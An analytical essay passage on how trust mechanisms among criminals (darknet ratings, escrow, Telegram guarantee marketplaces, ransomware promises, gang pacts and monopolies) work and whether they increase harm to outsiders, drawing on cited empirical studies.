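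Holtkamp and colleagues found that better ratings did not go with higher prices overall, but the results differed between prescription drugs, which a buyer can check against the manufacturer's markings, and products such as heroin and cocaine. When the share of a seller's ratings that were five stars rose by 10 percentage points, the price of non-prescription drugs rose by about 7 percent relative to that of prescription drugs. A similar rise in the share of positive written comments went with a relative increase of about 8 percent. Part of the difference for star ratings came from prescription drug prices falling as ratings rose, which the theory does not obviously explain. Harsher legal penalties for a drug made no consistent difference to the value of a good rating.

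Taylor (2026), in *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox*, found a more general premium. Among 43,208 listings on AlphaBay, higher ratings were associated with higher prices for nearly all types of product, while more positive written reviews were associated with higher prices less often. Taylor's results come closer to comparing different sellers, so the higher prices may partly reflect better goods. Holtkamp and colleagues looked at changes in the same seller's reputation, which removes much of that problem but leaves less variation to analyze. They also cite a meta-analysis of online markets in which a good reputation raised prices on average, but about 41 percent of the studies found no effect or a negative one.

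### Survival and income across eight markets

A rating can also help a seller stay in business even if it doesn't let him charge more. Cuevas and Christin studied eight markets that operated between 2011 and 2023. They counted a seller as gone after his last recorded sale and estimated how the risk of disappearing changed with his average rating. They converted every market's ratings to a five-point scale and controlled for the type of goods, presence on other markets and total earnings.

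| Market | Years observed | Sellers | Estimated sales | Change in risk of disappearing with one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 2011–13 | 2,336 | $62 million | −50% |
| Pandora | 2013–14 | 459 | $12 million | −31% (not significant) |
| Silk Road 2.0 | 2013–14 | 1,202 | $122 million | −49% |
| Agora | 2013–15 | 1,961 | $41 million | −39% |
| Evolution | 2014–15 | 2,352 | $44 million | −42% |
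| AlphaBay | 2014–17 | 6,101 | $219 million | −33% |
| Hansa | 2015–17 | 1,309 | $13 million | −50% |
| Nemesis | 2022–23 | 372 | $6 million | −64% |

The link is consistent, but it doesn't prove that bad ratings drove sellers out. The averages include ratings from a seller's final weeks. A seller who stops shipping and disappears with his customers' money gets angry reviews during those weeks, so his decision to leave can cause his low rating. A full point is also a large difference on markets where almost every seller's rating is close to five.

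Ratings were much less useful for predicting which sellers would leave soon. Sellers with the lowest average ratings mostly left only slightly sooner than a random sample of sellers. A model that used sales and listings as well as ratings was better at identifying sellers who were about to leave.

Cuevas and Christin then tried to predict which earnings quartile each seller would end up in. Removing data on ratings and reviews lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas removing revenue data lowered it by 16 points on average. Sellers who made a lot of money early usually went on to earn the most.

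This result may understate the value of reputation. Buyers can often see how much a seller has sold, and Cuevas and Christin suggest that a long sales record attracts customers because it is hard to fake, but they had counted that record as revenue rather than reputation. Ratings would also predict little if they worked so well that nearly every surviving seller had a good one.

### Inflated, faked and cashed in

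*How Darknet Sellers Build Trust*, published in Nautilus, reports an earlier count by Christin in which 97.8 percent of 184,804 pieces of feedback on Silk Road were positive and 1.4 percent were negative. On Abraxas, 96 percent of ratings were five stars. Most customers may have been satisfied, and the worst sellers may have left before they collected many complaints. Buyers could also be afraid to complain, since the seller knows where they live. On Agora, the ratings of new and established sellers differed by only 2 or 3 points out of 100, so buyers had to judge sellers by small differences.

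Sellers can also buy from themselves and leave glowing reviews, a practice Likmeta calls padding feedback in *The role of rating, feedback and reviews in cryptomarkets*. Christin's figures imply that Silk Road charged a commission of about 7.5 percent. At that rate, a seller who bought his own $10 item 100 times through invented customers would lose $75, or 75 cents per five-star review. Fake sales at higher prices cost more, which may be one reason buyers pay attention to a seller's volume of business.

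A rival can also buy a seller's goods to leave bad reviews. Cuevas and Christin calculated the cost of doing this to one of the largest sellers on Nemesis, who had an average of 4.99 from 742 reviews and whose cheapest item was $9. Lowering the seller's average by a full point would take about 250 one-star reviews and cost roughly $2,300, most of which would go to the seller. By the same formula, seven one-star reviews, costing $63, would have the same effect on a seller with only 20 reviews. Complaints on outside forums seem to do less damage. On Hansa, sellers whom forum users praised tended to last longer, but criticism had no clear effect, perhaps because other users disputed it.

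Even an honestly earned record can help a seller cheat his customers, because it persuades them to pay him without escrow. A seller who plans to retire no longer needs his good name, so he can take as many orders as possible and disappear with the money, which is called an exit scam. Buyers cannot predict this from his record, which looks the same as that of a seller who means to stay. Norbutas and colleagues argue that recent complaints may therefore be more informative to a loyal customer than years of good service.

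### A market for rippers

Two years before Silk Road opened, Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) that underground online markets could not work nearly as well as people claimed. They were writing about chat rooms where people traded stolen identities and tools for online fraud. These were full of "rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio considered the chat rooms textbook examples of Akerlof's market for bad used cars.

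Rippers in effect tax every deal, because buyers offer honest sellers less to cover the risk of being cheated. Criminals who form gangs and trade among themselves avoid this tax and make more money. On this view, the open chat rooms were left to newcomers, people without skills or allies, and the rippers who came to cheat them. Herley and Florêncio concluded that published estimates of the size of these markets were enormously exaggerated.

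The darknet data show that a large anonymous market can exist despite cheats. On the eight markets that Cuevas and Christin studied, buyers left almost 4 million pieces of feedback, and sales came to roughly $520 million. Sales figures are imprecise because researchers mostly infer them from reviews, which misses buyers who leave none and counts some fake purchases as real. For Silk Road, sales were substantial even by Cuevas and Christin's estimate of about $3 million a month. The Montana State thesis gives about $200 million over 34 months, or nearly $6 million a month.

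Herley and Florêncio were describing a different kind of market, so this does not refute them. The contrast is what one would expect if ratings and escrow make criminal trade possible. But the goods also differ. Drug users buy again, which gives a seller a reason to treat them well. Stolen data lose value as others use them, and a dishonest seller can sell the same list many times.

Some features of the chat rooms also survived on the darknet. Christin found a core of about 60 sellers on Silk Road, while most sellers left or went into hiding within a couple of weeks of first appearing. The discount that unrated sellers accept resembles the tax that honest traders paid because of rippers. Zajacz (2022) argues in *Silk Road* that the site's norms were too weak to control what its users could do anonymously. The sales figures don't show how often buyers were cheated, because many victims may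 never have left a review.

The evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a good rating is worth money to many darknet sellers and helps strangers make a first deal that both of them want. The researchers measured prices, buyers' choices and sellers' careers, but not what happened to anyone outside the sale. Cuevas and Christin suggest that better ratings could steer drug users away from dangerously adulterated products, but those users are parties to the sale. AlphaBay's sellers also offered weapons, fake identification and bank account information. Their ratings came from buyers, so the owner of a stolen bank account could not rate the seller who sold its details.

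## Escrow in scam marketplaces and promises in ransomware

People who lose their savings to online fraudsters, like the owners of stolen bank accounts, have no say in the criminal deals that harm them. Since about 2021, many of the fraudsters' suppliers have traded on the messaging app Telegram, in marketplaces that depend mainly on escrow.

### How escrow works

In a sale through escrow, the buyer sends the payment to an intermediary, who tells the seller that the money has arrived. Once the seller delivers and the buyer confirms receiving what he ordered, the intermediary pays the seller, usually after taking a fee. If the buyer says nothing arrived, the intermediary hears both sides and decides who gets the money.

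In China, escrow was routine in lawful shopping long before criminals adopted it on a large scale. Chris d'Eon, a cybercrime researcher at the security company Flare, traces the criminal version to Alipay, which the e-commerce company Alibaba launched in 2003 for its shopping site Taobao. Few Chinese adults had credit cards, and hardly anyone would send money to a stranger for goods they had not received. By early 2004, 70 percent of Taobao's listings used escrow. Criminal marketplaces later copied the procedure and Alipay's name for it, *danbao* (guarantee).

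Escrow works even where ratings do not, with sellers who are about to retire and newcomers who have no ratings. These sellers can't run off with the buyer's money because the escrow agent still holds it. Escrow also makes the seller safer, since he knows before shipping that the buyer has paid.

The intermediary still has to find out what happened. A buyer of stolen card numbers can copy the list and then claim it was useless, and returning it would not undo the copying. A buyer may also never confirm delivery. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) describes escrow programs that set a deadline after which the seller can collect the money without the buyer's agreement. This protects sellers from silent buyers but hurts an honest buyer who misses the deadline.

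Some criminal forums require escrow. On exploit.in, people sell software that hides malware from antivirus programs. According to *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), intermediaries called guarantors hold the money and judge disputes there, and buyers see a seller's willingness to use one as a sign of honesty. Moderators close the threads of sellers who break the rules and demand a deposit of $500 to $1,500 to reopen them.

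### When the operator runs away

Escrow moves the temptation to steal from the seller to the intermediary, who holds many buyers' money at once. Suppose a market has the same sales every week, charges a 5 percent fee and holds each payment for two weeks. Its operator always holds two weeks' sales, and would need 40 weeks to earn that much in fees. If he has no running costs and does not mind waiting for his money, he makes more by stealing the payments once he expects the market to last less than 40 more weeks. In general, the threshold is the holding time divided by the fee. If he held each payment for only two days, it would fall to about six weeks.

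Market size does not affect this calculation, because ten times the sales bring ten times the fees and ten times the loot. By contrast, d'Eon argues that Chinese darknet markets tended to end in theft once users' balances grew large enough. Size could still matter if a big market attracts more police, or if one large theft is enough to retire on. An operator who expects his market to shrink also has more reason to steal now, while he still holds a lot of money.

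Operators have given in to this temptation many times. Evolution closed in 2015 in an exit scam. *Anonymous online purchases with exhaustive operational security* (2015) estimates that the administrators took about $15 million from users' escrow accounts, less than half the other estimate of $34 million. Tea Horse Ancient Road, a Chinese darknet market that had advertised heavily on Twitter and Telegram, vanished with its users' bitcoin. According to d'Eon, exit scams and police crackdowns were the two main reasons such markets closed.

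These thefts show that an anonymous operator's reputation does little to protect other people's money. But some of Evolution's sellers moved to another market with an escrow service, which suggests that they would rather risk occasionally losing a balance than trade without a market.

Alibaba faces the same temptation, but it is a public company with auditors and regulators. A criminal market needs some other check on its operator. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* mentions two: letting a majority of several mediators decide each case, and making the mediator post a bond. Someone must then be trusted to hold the bond, although a program on a blockchain could hold it instead.

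### Deposits, staff and rules

A guarantee marketplace runs on a messaging app, and its operator holds deposits and escrowed payments for vendors who supply fraudsters and money launderers. Recorded Future's *Evolution of Chinese-Language Guarantee Telegram Marketplaces* describes one called Dabai Guarantee, which probably opened in December 2024. To open a public group there, a vendor deposits USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar, and the marketplace displays the amount next to the group's name. Dabai's staff receive and release payments, introduce customers and arbitrate disputes. On guarantee marketplaces, a vendor who cheats a buyer forfeits his deposit.

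Dabai guarantees only deals that the parties have reported to its staff, so people who trade privately do so at their own risk. The head of each group answers for his salespeople's misconduct, much as a prison gang answers for its members' debts. Impostors are a constant problem, and the rules warn that anyone who starts a private conversation claiming to be staff is a swindler.

The deposits are often small compared with the deals. The head of the group that Recorded Future followed recruited teams to buy goods in Japan and South Korea, probably with stolen payment details. His deposit grew from 485 USDT in March 2025 to 1,000, yet he announced a payment of 10,629 USDT to one team for a single job. The threat of losing 1,000 USDT would hardly stop him from cheating a team he owed ten times as much. The escrowed payment must therefore be the teams' main protection, and the deposit may mainly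 discourage people from opening a group just to steal.

Most vendors deposit between a few hundred and a thousand USDT, but a few deposit much more. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) examines one vendor, Tajin Group, that claimed to have deposited 208,848 USDT with Xinbi Guarantee. Guarantee marketplaces typically require vendors to use only one marketplace at a time. Tajin followed this rule, selling through Dabai from May 2025 to April 2026 and then starting on Xinbi around May.

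Recorded Future infers that the operators of rival marketplaces probably have an understanding about this. If so, the rule makes it harder for vendors to play one operator off against another, much like the New York garbage haulers' agreement not to take each other's customers. But a vendor might also want to avoid tying up two deposits, and we can't tell from one vendor's move how often others break the rule.

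d’Eon argues that operators on Telegram have more to lose from an exit scam than darknet administrators did, because they have a brand to protect and a steady income from deposits and listing fees. Fees do make it more worthwhile to stay. A deposit that the operator must eventually return has the opposite effect, since he can steal it along with the escrowed payments. In the earlier example, deposits worth another two weeks' sales would raise the threshold from 40 weeks to 80.

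Telegram itself supplies little of this trust. *Where is Dmitry going?* (2024) examined a selection of mainly Russian-speaking criminal channels and found only a small fraction of the safeguards common on criminal forums. It concluded that such channels might at most support low-value crime among strangers. Guarantee marketplaces on the same app have handled tens of billions of dollars. The comparison is imperfect because their customers and goods are different, but the contrast is what one would expect if the operators' guarantees matter more than the app.

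### What the vendors sell

Vendors on these marketplaces offer money laundering, stolen personal data, fake identity documents, phone cards and deepfake tools. Much of the demand comes from compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where workers befriend or court strangers online and steer them into fake investments. Cambodia banned online gambling in 2019, and the pandemic soon cut off casino tourism. According to d’Eon, casino operators began using their empty gaming floors and dormitories for fraud, and by the early 2020s the compounds held tens of thousands of trafficked workers.

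The compounds also use guarantee marketplaces to recruit workers and buy restraints. The outsiders harmed by these deals therefore include people the compounds hold by force as well as people who lose their savings. Selling a worker to a compound harms the worker even if the compound never defrauds anybody.

### Huione and its successors

Huione Guarantee, the first big marketplace of this type, began in 2021 as a service of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic drew attention to it in July 2024 and estimates that it received more than $31 billion before going offline, which would make it the largest illegal online marketplace on record.

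In May 2025, the US Treasury named Huione Group a money-laundering concern, and twelve days later Telegram banned its marketplace, Huione Guarantee. Payments to the marketplace fell almost to zero. But Huione owned 30 percent of a competitor, Tudou Guarantee, and the vendors moved there at once. According to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*, Tudou was soon taking in as much as Huione had before the ban. More than 30 other successors appeared within a few months.

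Tudou closed in January 2026 after processing about $12 billion. Around the same time, police arrested Chen Zhi, chairman of Prince Group, a conglomerate that d'Eon describes as the largest operator of scam compounds. CertiK's *In-Depth Research on the Telegram Escrow Market* attributes Tudou's closure to the political pressure that followed his arrest. Neither Huione nor Tudou appears to have closed because its operators ran off with the money, which is consistent with d'Eon's argument about their incentives. But outside pressure ended both within five years, so neither was tested for long.

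Vendors then gathered on Xinbi Guarantee, which had opened in 2022. CertiK's explanation is that people prefer an escrow service that already holds a lot of money and has settled many disputes, and that a market with more vendors attracts more buyers. Telegram had banned Xinbi on the same day as Huione, but Xinbi rebuilt its channels. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* found that in January 2026, as Tudou was closing, Xinbi was preparing to use other platforms.

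Britain imposed sanctions on Xinbi in March 2026, and the United States followed on September 9. Elliptic estimated that Xinbi had handled at least $24 billion by then (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). More than 4,600 vendors were using it. American authorities seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets, two of which had collected vendors' payments. They also obtained a warrant for the marketplace's Telegram channels, and the main channel disappeared. The sanctions extended to the makers of a payment app and an encrypted messaging app, whom the authorities accused of supporting Xinbi.

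The seizure amounted to about 0.2 percent of what Xinbi had handled, but its effect on trust could be much larger. Elliptic said that the risk of further freezes "undermines the core mechanism these marketplaces rely on", as Muncaster (2026) reports in *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*. A vendor who cannot withdraw his deposit may not know whether the authorities have frozen it or the operator is stealing it. Xinbi publicly blamed Tether, which issues USDT, and said it would switch to a currency that is harder to seize. One of Elliptic's founders told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find that very difficult under the sanctions.

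### Sales are not losses

The billions that pass through these marketplaces do not measure victims' losses. Suppose a fraudster steals $100,000, launders it through one vendor, and then spends $20,000 of it on stolen data from another. The marketplace's transactions may total $120,000, or more if the launderer passes the money on through a third vendor, but the victim lost $100,000. Some payments may also be unrelated to fraud, since people use the same vendors for gambling or to move money out of China.

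Sales can also understate the harm. A fraudster might buy a list of phone numbers for $500, use it to steal $100,000, and launder the money somewhere else. The price of a trafficked worker is almost useless as a measure of how much the worker suffers in captivity.

Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024, in 41,557 complaints averaging about $140,000. In 2025 the reported losses exceeded $7.2 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*. These figures exclude victims who never complained and victims in other countries, but include frauds that never involved a guarantee marketplace, so they can't be used to calculate the marketplaces' share of losses.

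Even the sales estimates are uncertain, because analysts have to work out which wallets belong to a marketplace. TRM Labs puts Xinbi's total above $36 billion, about 50% more than Elliptic's minimum. Headlines about Huione can also mislead, because Elliptic's $134 billion total combines the marketplace's $31 billion with the $103 billion that a separate payment company in the same group received.

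### Paying a ransom on trust

Ransomware gangs encrypt an organization's files and demand money for the key. The victim normally has to pay before receiving the key, so the gang needs the victim to believe it will deliver. Suppose a company would spend $2 million to rebuild its files. If it thinks it has an even chance of getting a working key, it should pay no more than $1 million. If it is 95 percent sure, it could reasonably pay up to $1.9 million. A gang known for keeping its word can therefore charge almost twice as much as one whose victims expect even odds.

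A ransomware gang can easily keep this promise, since sending a key takes little effort. Few victims talk openly about paying, but professional negotiators handle many cases and learn which gangs deliver. Their advice works like a reputation system, protecting their clients but also rewarding reliable gangs.

Evidence is mixed on how much data victims recover after paying. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that 98 percent of victims who paid in late 2019 received a working decryption tool, and that these tools recovered 97 percent of the data on average. In a 2021 survey by the security company Sophos, organizations that had paid recovered only 65 percent of their data on average, and just 8 percent recovered all of it. Coveware could steer its clients away from unreliable gangs, which may explain part of the difference. Both companies sell services to potential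 victims. The figures suggest that most gangs sent a decryption tool but that it often worked badly.

Many gangs also steal a copy of the files and promise to delete it after payment. A victim can test a decryption key but cannot check that every copy is gone, and the gang can still use or sell the data. In 2020 Coveware reported that some gangs had demanded more money weeks after a victim paid, or had published the data despite being paid. When British police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid.

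Once a ransomware gang has attacked a company, the company is better off if the gang keeps its promises. But that reliability also makes the next attack more profitable. Neither the next victim nor the patients and customers whose records the gang has copied have a say in whether the company pays.

### An affiliate who said he was cheated

Ransomware gangs have a trust problem because they divide the work. Operators typically supply the software and a negotiation website, while partners called affiliates break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. If the ransom goes to the operators first, the affiliate has to trust them to pass on his share. In 2020 the gang REvil deposited about $1 million in bitcoin on a Russian-language forum to show prospective affiliates that it was serious.

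In February 2024, an affiliate of the gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the United States. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid about $22 million. Soon afterwards, someone claiming to be the affiliate complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV's operators had suspended his account and kept the whole ransom. He added that he still had the stolen data.

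ALPHV's website then displayed a notice saying the police had seized it. Researchers found that the operators had copied the notice from an earlier, real seizure, and Britain's National Crime Agency denied involvement in a new one. Blaming the police would have helped the operators hide a theft. The affiliate could have lied about his share, but the payment and the fake notice are both consistent with his account.

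The theft also made financial sense. The FBI estimated that ALPHV had collected nearly $300 million in ransoms in just under two years. ALPHV's operators normally kept 10 to 20 percent of each ransom, so cheating this one affiliate brought them roughly what they would otherwise have earned in six to fifteen months. The FBI had disrupted the gang in December 2023, and the operators may have doubted that they could keep operating that long.

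UnitedHealth did not get what it had paid for either. In April 2024, another gang, RansomHub, threatened to publish the Change Healthcare data unless it received a ransom too. The breach eventually affected about 190 million people. They had no part in the agreement between ALPHV and its affiliate, but when it collapsed, the unpaid affiliate still had their records. RansomHub recruited affiliates by letting them collect the ransoms themselves and pass on 10 percent, so its operators had to trust the affiliates instead.

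## Whether more trust among criminals means more harm to others

The Change Healthcare case suggests that criminals' broken promises can harm outsiders as much as the ones they keep. How trust among criminals affects other people depends on what the criminals use it for and who bears the harm.

### Who bears the cost

| Activity | Who has to trust whom | Who pays without having agreed |
|---|---|---|
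| Drug sales | Buyer and seller | Users' families, and neighbors caught up in violence |
| Price-fixing | Rival firms | Customers |
| Extortion | Members of a gang, or rival gangs | Businesses and their customers |
| Fraud | Fraudsters and their suppliers | People who lose savings, and captive workers |
| Ransomware | Operators and affiliates, gang and victim | Later victims, and people whose records the gang copied |

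Illegal cooperation and harmful cooperation only partly overlap. Harmful cooperation can be legal, as it was when some American states enforced retail price agreements. A truce between two criminal gangs may save bystanders' lives.

Drug sales are the hardest to classify, because the buyer, who bears most of the risk, has agreed to the purchase. Someone who thinks addiction makes this consent meaningless will count the buyer as a victim and estimate much more harm. Harmful cooperation, as defined here, harms outsiders more than it benefits the parties. When a gang takes $20 from a shopkeeper, the payment alone doesn't meet this definition, because the gang gains exactly what he loses. Extortion meets it because of its other effects, such as fear, injuries and sales that no longer happen.

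### Buchanan's defense of a criminal monopoly

In *Defense of Organized Crime* (1972, now usually cited in its 1973 version), the economist James Buchanan argued that monopoly has an advantage when the product is harmful, because a monopolist raises the price and sells less, which is why economists usually object to monopolies. He added that the police can watch a few large groups more cheaply than many small ones. *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018) reports that Buchanan and Schelling both suggested that a monopolist might limit violence to avoid attracting the police.

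Suppose the price of a drug is 10 minus the quantity sold, and each unit costs 2 to supply. Competing sellers push the price down to 2 and sell 8 units. A monopolist who sells Q units earns (10 − Q − 2)Q, which is highest when Q is 4 and the price is 6. If the harm to outsiders is 3 per unit sold, the monopoly cuts the total harm from 24 to 12.

Outsiders gain from the monopoly in this example even if the harm per unit is tiny, because the monopoly sells 4 fewer units. Buyers lose 24, because under competition they get drugs worth 32 more to them than they pay, and under monopoly only 8 more. The monopolist gains 16, so buyers and seller together are 8 worse off. The harm outsiders avoid exceeds that loss if each unit does more than 2 of harm.

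The sellers could reach the same result by forming a cartel, which requires them to trust each other. Most devices on darknet markets create trust between sellers and buyers, which raises sales instead of reducing them. Suppose the fear of being cheated adds 4 to the cost of every unit, through precautions and wasted trips. Competing sellers then sell only 4 units. An escrow service that removes the extra cost doubles both sales and harm.

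| | Buyers cannot trust sellers | Buyers can trust sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 4 units, harm of 12 | 8 units, harm of 24 |
| Sellers collude | 2 units, harm of 6 | 4 units, harm of 12 |

A market that gains both kinds of trust ends up with as much harm as it had with neither. This may be common, because an organization strong enough to keep rivals out can often guarantee quality too, as the camorrista did in the Neapolitan horse market.

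Real monopolists may not behave like the one in the example. The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a Brazilian prison gang, dominates the wholesale drug trade in the city of São Paulo. Investigators with access to wiretaps told Biderman and colleagues that the PCC diluted its drugs and did not raise the price. In one operation, the police seized more than a kilogram of supposed cocaine but could not prove it was illegal, because it contained so little of the drug. Dilution may reduce the amount of cocaine people take, but whatever replaces it can also hurt them.

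A monopolist also has profits, some of which can go to officials. In the example he earns 16, where competing sellers earned nothing. A police officer who profits from a trade has little reason to want it to shrink. Sisk (1982), in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, re-examined the case for encouraging criminal monopolies by treating police officers as suppliers to the criminals.

### When extorting gangs made peace

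Buchanan's argument is about products people want to buy. Extortion is not one of them, so an agreement among extortionists does not obviously benefit the people who pay, except that it may stop the extortionists from killing each other.

In 2015 El Salvador had the highest murder rate in the world, at 103 per 100,000 people. Two gangs, Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13) and Barrio 18, were fighting over territory, largely so they could extort the businesses there. On March 26, 2016, their leaders unexpectedly announced a pact. The gangs would stay out of each other's territory and stop attacking each other's members. A 12-member committee dealt with violations, much as the New York garbage haulers' grievance committee had dealt with stolen customers. "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here," one gang representative said. The national homicide rate fell by nearly half within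 three months and stayed near that level through 2019.

*Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) examines how the pact affected the amounts gangs extorted. It uses the records of a large wholesale distributor whose trucks deliver food, household goods and medicines throughout the country. When a gang demands money, the driver calls the company's security team, which confirms the amount with the gang's representative and records it, making it harder for drivers to invent payments. The records cover 51,576 payments between 2012 and 2019, ranging from 50 cents to $140. A truck that had to pay typically paid about $16 in a day, roughly half the cost of the driver's labor.

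Brown and colleagues compared gang homicides before and after the pact in two groups of municipalities. In the first group, both gangs had been killing people in the three years before it. In the second, one gang had committed nearly all the gang killings, so it had no serious local rival to make peace with. Gang homicides fell in the first group and hardly changed in the second.

Payments in the two groups had followed similar trends before the pact. Afterwards they rose by 20 to 25 percent in the formerly contested municipalities, relative to the others. The gangs took more each time but did not collect noticeably more often. Police also arrested more gang members for threats, which suggests that the gangs were putting more effort into extortion now that they were not fighting each other.

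The distributor passed nearly all of the increase on to shops. Its margin, the difference between what it pays manufacturers and what it charges shops, rose by about 12 percent on the deliveries closest to where gangs collected. Margins rose most on goods such as staple foods, which people keep buying when prices go up. Pharmacies' prices for medicines rose by about 8 percent. Hospital visits for chronic conditions that depend on regular medication rose by about 9 percent, a loss to patients that brought the gangs nothing. The increase was particularly clear for diabetes.

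The contested municipalities were more developed than the others, so something else might have raised payments there after March 2016. But Brown and colleagues found no rise in household income or spending that would explain the increase. They got similar results when they used prison records instead of homicides to identify contested areas. Prices also rose for medicines from other distributors, so the effect was not limited to one company. The estimate of 20 to 25 percent has a wide margin of error, but an increase is well supported.

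Whether the pact did more harm than good is much less clear. Brown and colleagues put a monetary value on the lives saved and concluded that the cost of higher extortion cancels a sizable part of the benefit, and perhaps all of it. The answer depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. It also depends on whose lives count, because some of the people the pact protected were gang members who were parties to it, while a diabetic who could no longer afford her medicine had no part in it.

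### Why peace made extortion more expensive

If gangs extort businesses mainly to pay for a war, they may take less once the war ends. In Brown and colleagues' model they take more, because a gang that is fighting a rival finds it more expensive to collect. For two equal gangs, the most profitable charge per unit of goods works out as

e = (α − 4φh)/(2β),

where h is the violence each gang uses against the other, φ is the cost of fighting, and α and β describe the demand for the goods. Take α = 3, β = 15 and φ = 1, which are among the values they simulate. Rival gangs then choose h = 1/4 and charge about 0.067 per unit. If they make peace, h falls to zero and the charge rises to 0.10, an increase of half. Where one gang already has a municipality to itself, it charges 0.10 from the start, so a pact changes nothing.

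In the model, each business faces only one gang, as the Salvadoran distributor did. A shopkeeper who can choose between two gangs for protection is better off, because they have to compete for his payment. An agreement between the gangs would end that competition and raise the price.

A truck that must pay several gangs on the same road may benefit if the gangs coordinate. Suppose the number of trips is 10 minus the total toll. Two gangs that set their tolls separately will each charge 3.33, because neither considers the income the other loses when its toll drives trucks away. The total toll is then 6.67, and 3.33 trips take place. If the gangs coordinate, they charge a total of 5, and 5 trips take place. Each truck pays less, and the gangs' combined income still rises from about 22 to 25.

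Salvadoran trucks, however, could generally drive through a gang's territory without paying if they made no delivery there. Brown and colleagues also found that the amount paid at one stop had little to do with the number of payments elsewhere on the route. They contrast this with Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron's study of bribes at officials' checkpoints, where the amount did depend on the number of checkpoints.

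### Violence under a dominant gang

The PCC began in São Paulo's prisons in the early 1990s and dominated them by the early 2000s. Like the Mexican Mafia, it has power over criminals outside because they expect to return to prison. It supplies drugs on credit to dealers in favelas, the city's poor and often informal settlements. It lets the dealers run their own business, but it holds hearings to settle disputes and forbids killings it has not authorized. A wholesaler has a commercial interest in peace among its dealers, since gunfights raise their costs and frighten customers away.

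São Paulo's homicide rate fell from almost 50 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 10 in 2013. To find out whether the PCC contributed to this, Biderman and colleagues used calls to an anonymous crime hotline to estimate when it arrived in each of 510 favelas between 2005 and 2009. They then compared favelas where it had arrived with those it reached later. Violent crime fell by about 8 to 11 percent after the PCC arrived, depending on the controls, and nearly all of the decline was in the more violent favelas. Property crime showed no clear change. Murders were too rare in any one favela to give a reliable estimate of the PCC's effect on murder alone.

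Hotline calls are an imperfect measure of where the gang operated. In May 2006 the PCC launched a wave of attacks on the security forces, and the share of these favelas with a recorded PCC presence jumped from 46 to 74 percent in less than two months. Some callers may just have been hearing more about the PCC. Residents of a favela under gang rule may also be afraid to report crimes. But the share of assault victims in favelas who said they had reported the crime rose from 38 percent in a 2003 survey to 54 percent in a 2008 survey, so underreporting is unlikely to explain the fall in violent crime.

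Other researchers credit the state government. Freire (2018), in *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil*, compared the state with a weighted average of other Brazilian states. By 2009, São Paulo had 15 homicides per 100,000 people, against 32 in the comparison. Freire attributes the difference, about 20,000 lives over ten years, to policies including gun control, more imprisonment and computerized crime mapping. He argues against the PCC explanation on the grounds that homicides began falling in 1999, before the gang had consolidated its power, and fell in towns and population groups it had little control over. Justus, Cerqueira and colleagues (2018), in *The "São Paulo Mystery"*, also found no support for the PCC explanation at the state level. De Mello and Schneider (2010), in *Assessing São Paulo's Large Drop in Homicides*, examined demographic change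 as well as policy. Both later worked on the favela study, so accepting a role for the PCC does not mean rejecting other causes.

In *Peace Dividends*, Pantaleão (2025) defends the PCC explanation, arguing that the gang spread through the favelas mostly between 2003 and 2006, earlier than Freire assumes, and that homicides fell fastest there. He also criticizes Justus and colleagues for measuring the PCC's strength by where it attacked in 2006, since the gang chose its targets for strategic reasons. Another problem is that Freire's method captures everything that set São Paulo apart after 1999, so if the PCC did save lives, his estimate of the government's effect would include them.

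The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the 510 favelas accounted for only 12 percent of the city's violent crime. A 10 percent fall there reduces the city's total by little more than 1 percent, whereas the homicide rate fell by about 80 percent. The PCC may well have made these favelas safer while contributing little to the overall decline. But the favela comparison would miss anything the gang did everywhere at once, such as ending prison feuds that had spread to the streets.

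Pantaleão also looked for economic effects in 206 districts that contain favelas. After the PCC arrived in a district, formal jobs rose by 15.5 percent and the number of formal businesses by 23.7 percent, compared with districts it had not yet reached. Most of the growth was in commerce, and some of it may have come from existing traders registering their businesses. Satellite images showed that favelas became slightly brighter at night, though this result disappeared under one alternative method. These estimates rely on the same hotline data, so they share its weaknesses.

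Growth under the PCC contrasts with the damage that mafias did in southern Italy. Pantaleão attributes the difference to the PCC earning its money mainly from drug sales and not systematically extorting residents or shops. It benefits from quiet streets and takes little from residents. The Salvadoran gangs got most of their income from local businesses, so peace between the gangs gave them more time to collect it.

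The PCC's discipline, which stopped dealers from killing each other, also made it possible to organize violence against the state. The gang launched the May 2006 attacks reportedly because the authorities had decided to move some of its leaders to a maximum-security prison. More than 150 people died in the attacks and the police retaliation that followed. Biderman and colleagues consider it very risky for a government to tolerate such an organization, even though their results support part of Buchanan's argument.

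### Drug sales that move online

A darknet market could reduce violence because a buyer and seller who never meet cannot rob or shoot each other. But it could also bring in customers who would never approach a street dealer. Suppose a street sale does 3 units of harm to bystanders and an online sale does 1. If a share m of online sales replaces street sales, each online sale adds 1 unit of harm and removes 3m on average, so the market reduces harm only if m is more than a third. Better ratings and escrow may therefore reduce or increase harm, depending on how many of the additional customers would otherwise have bought on the street.

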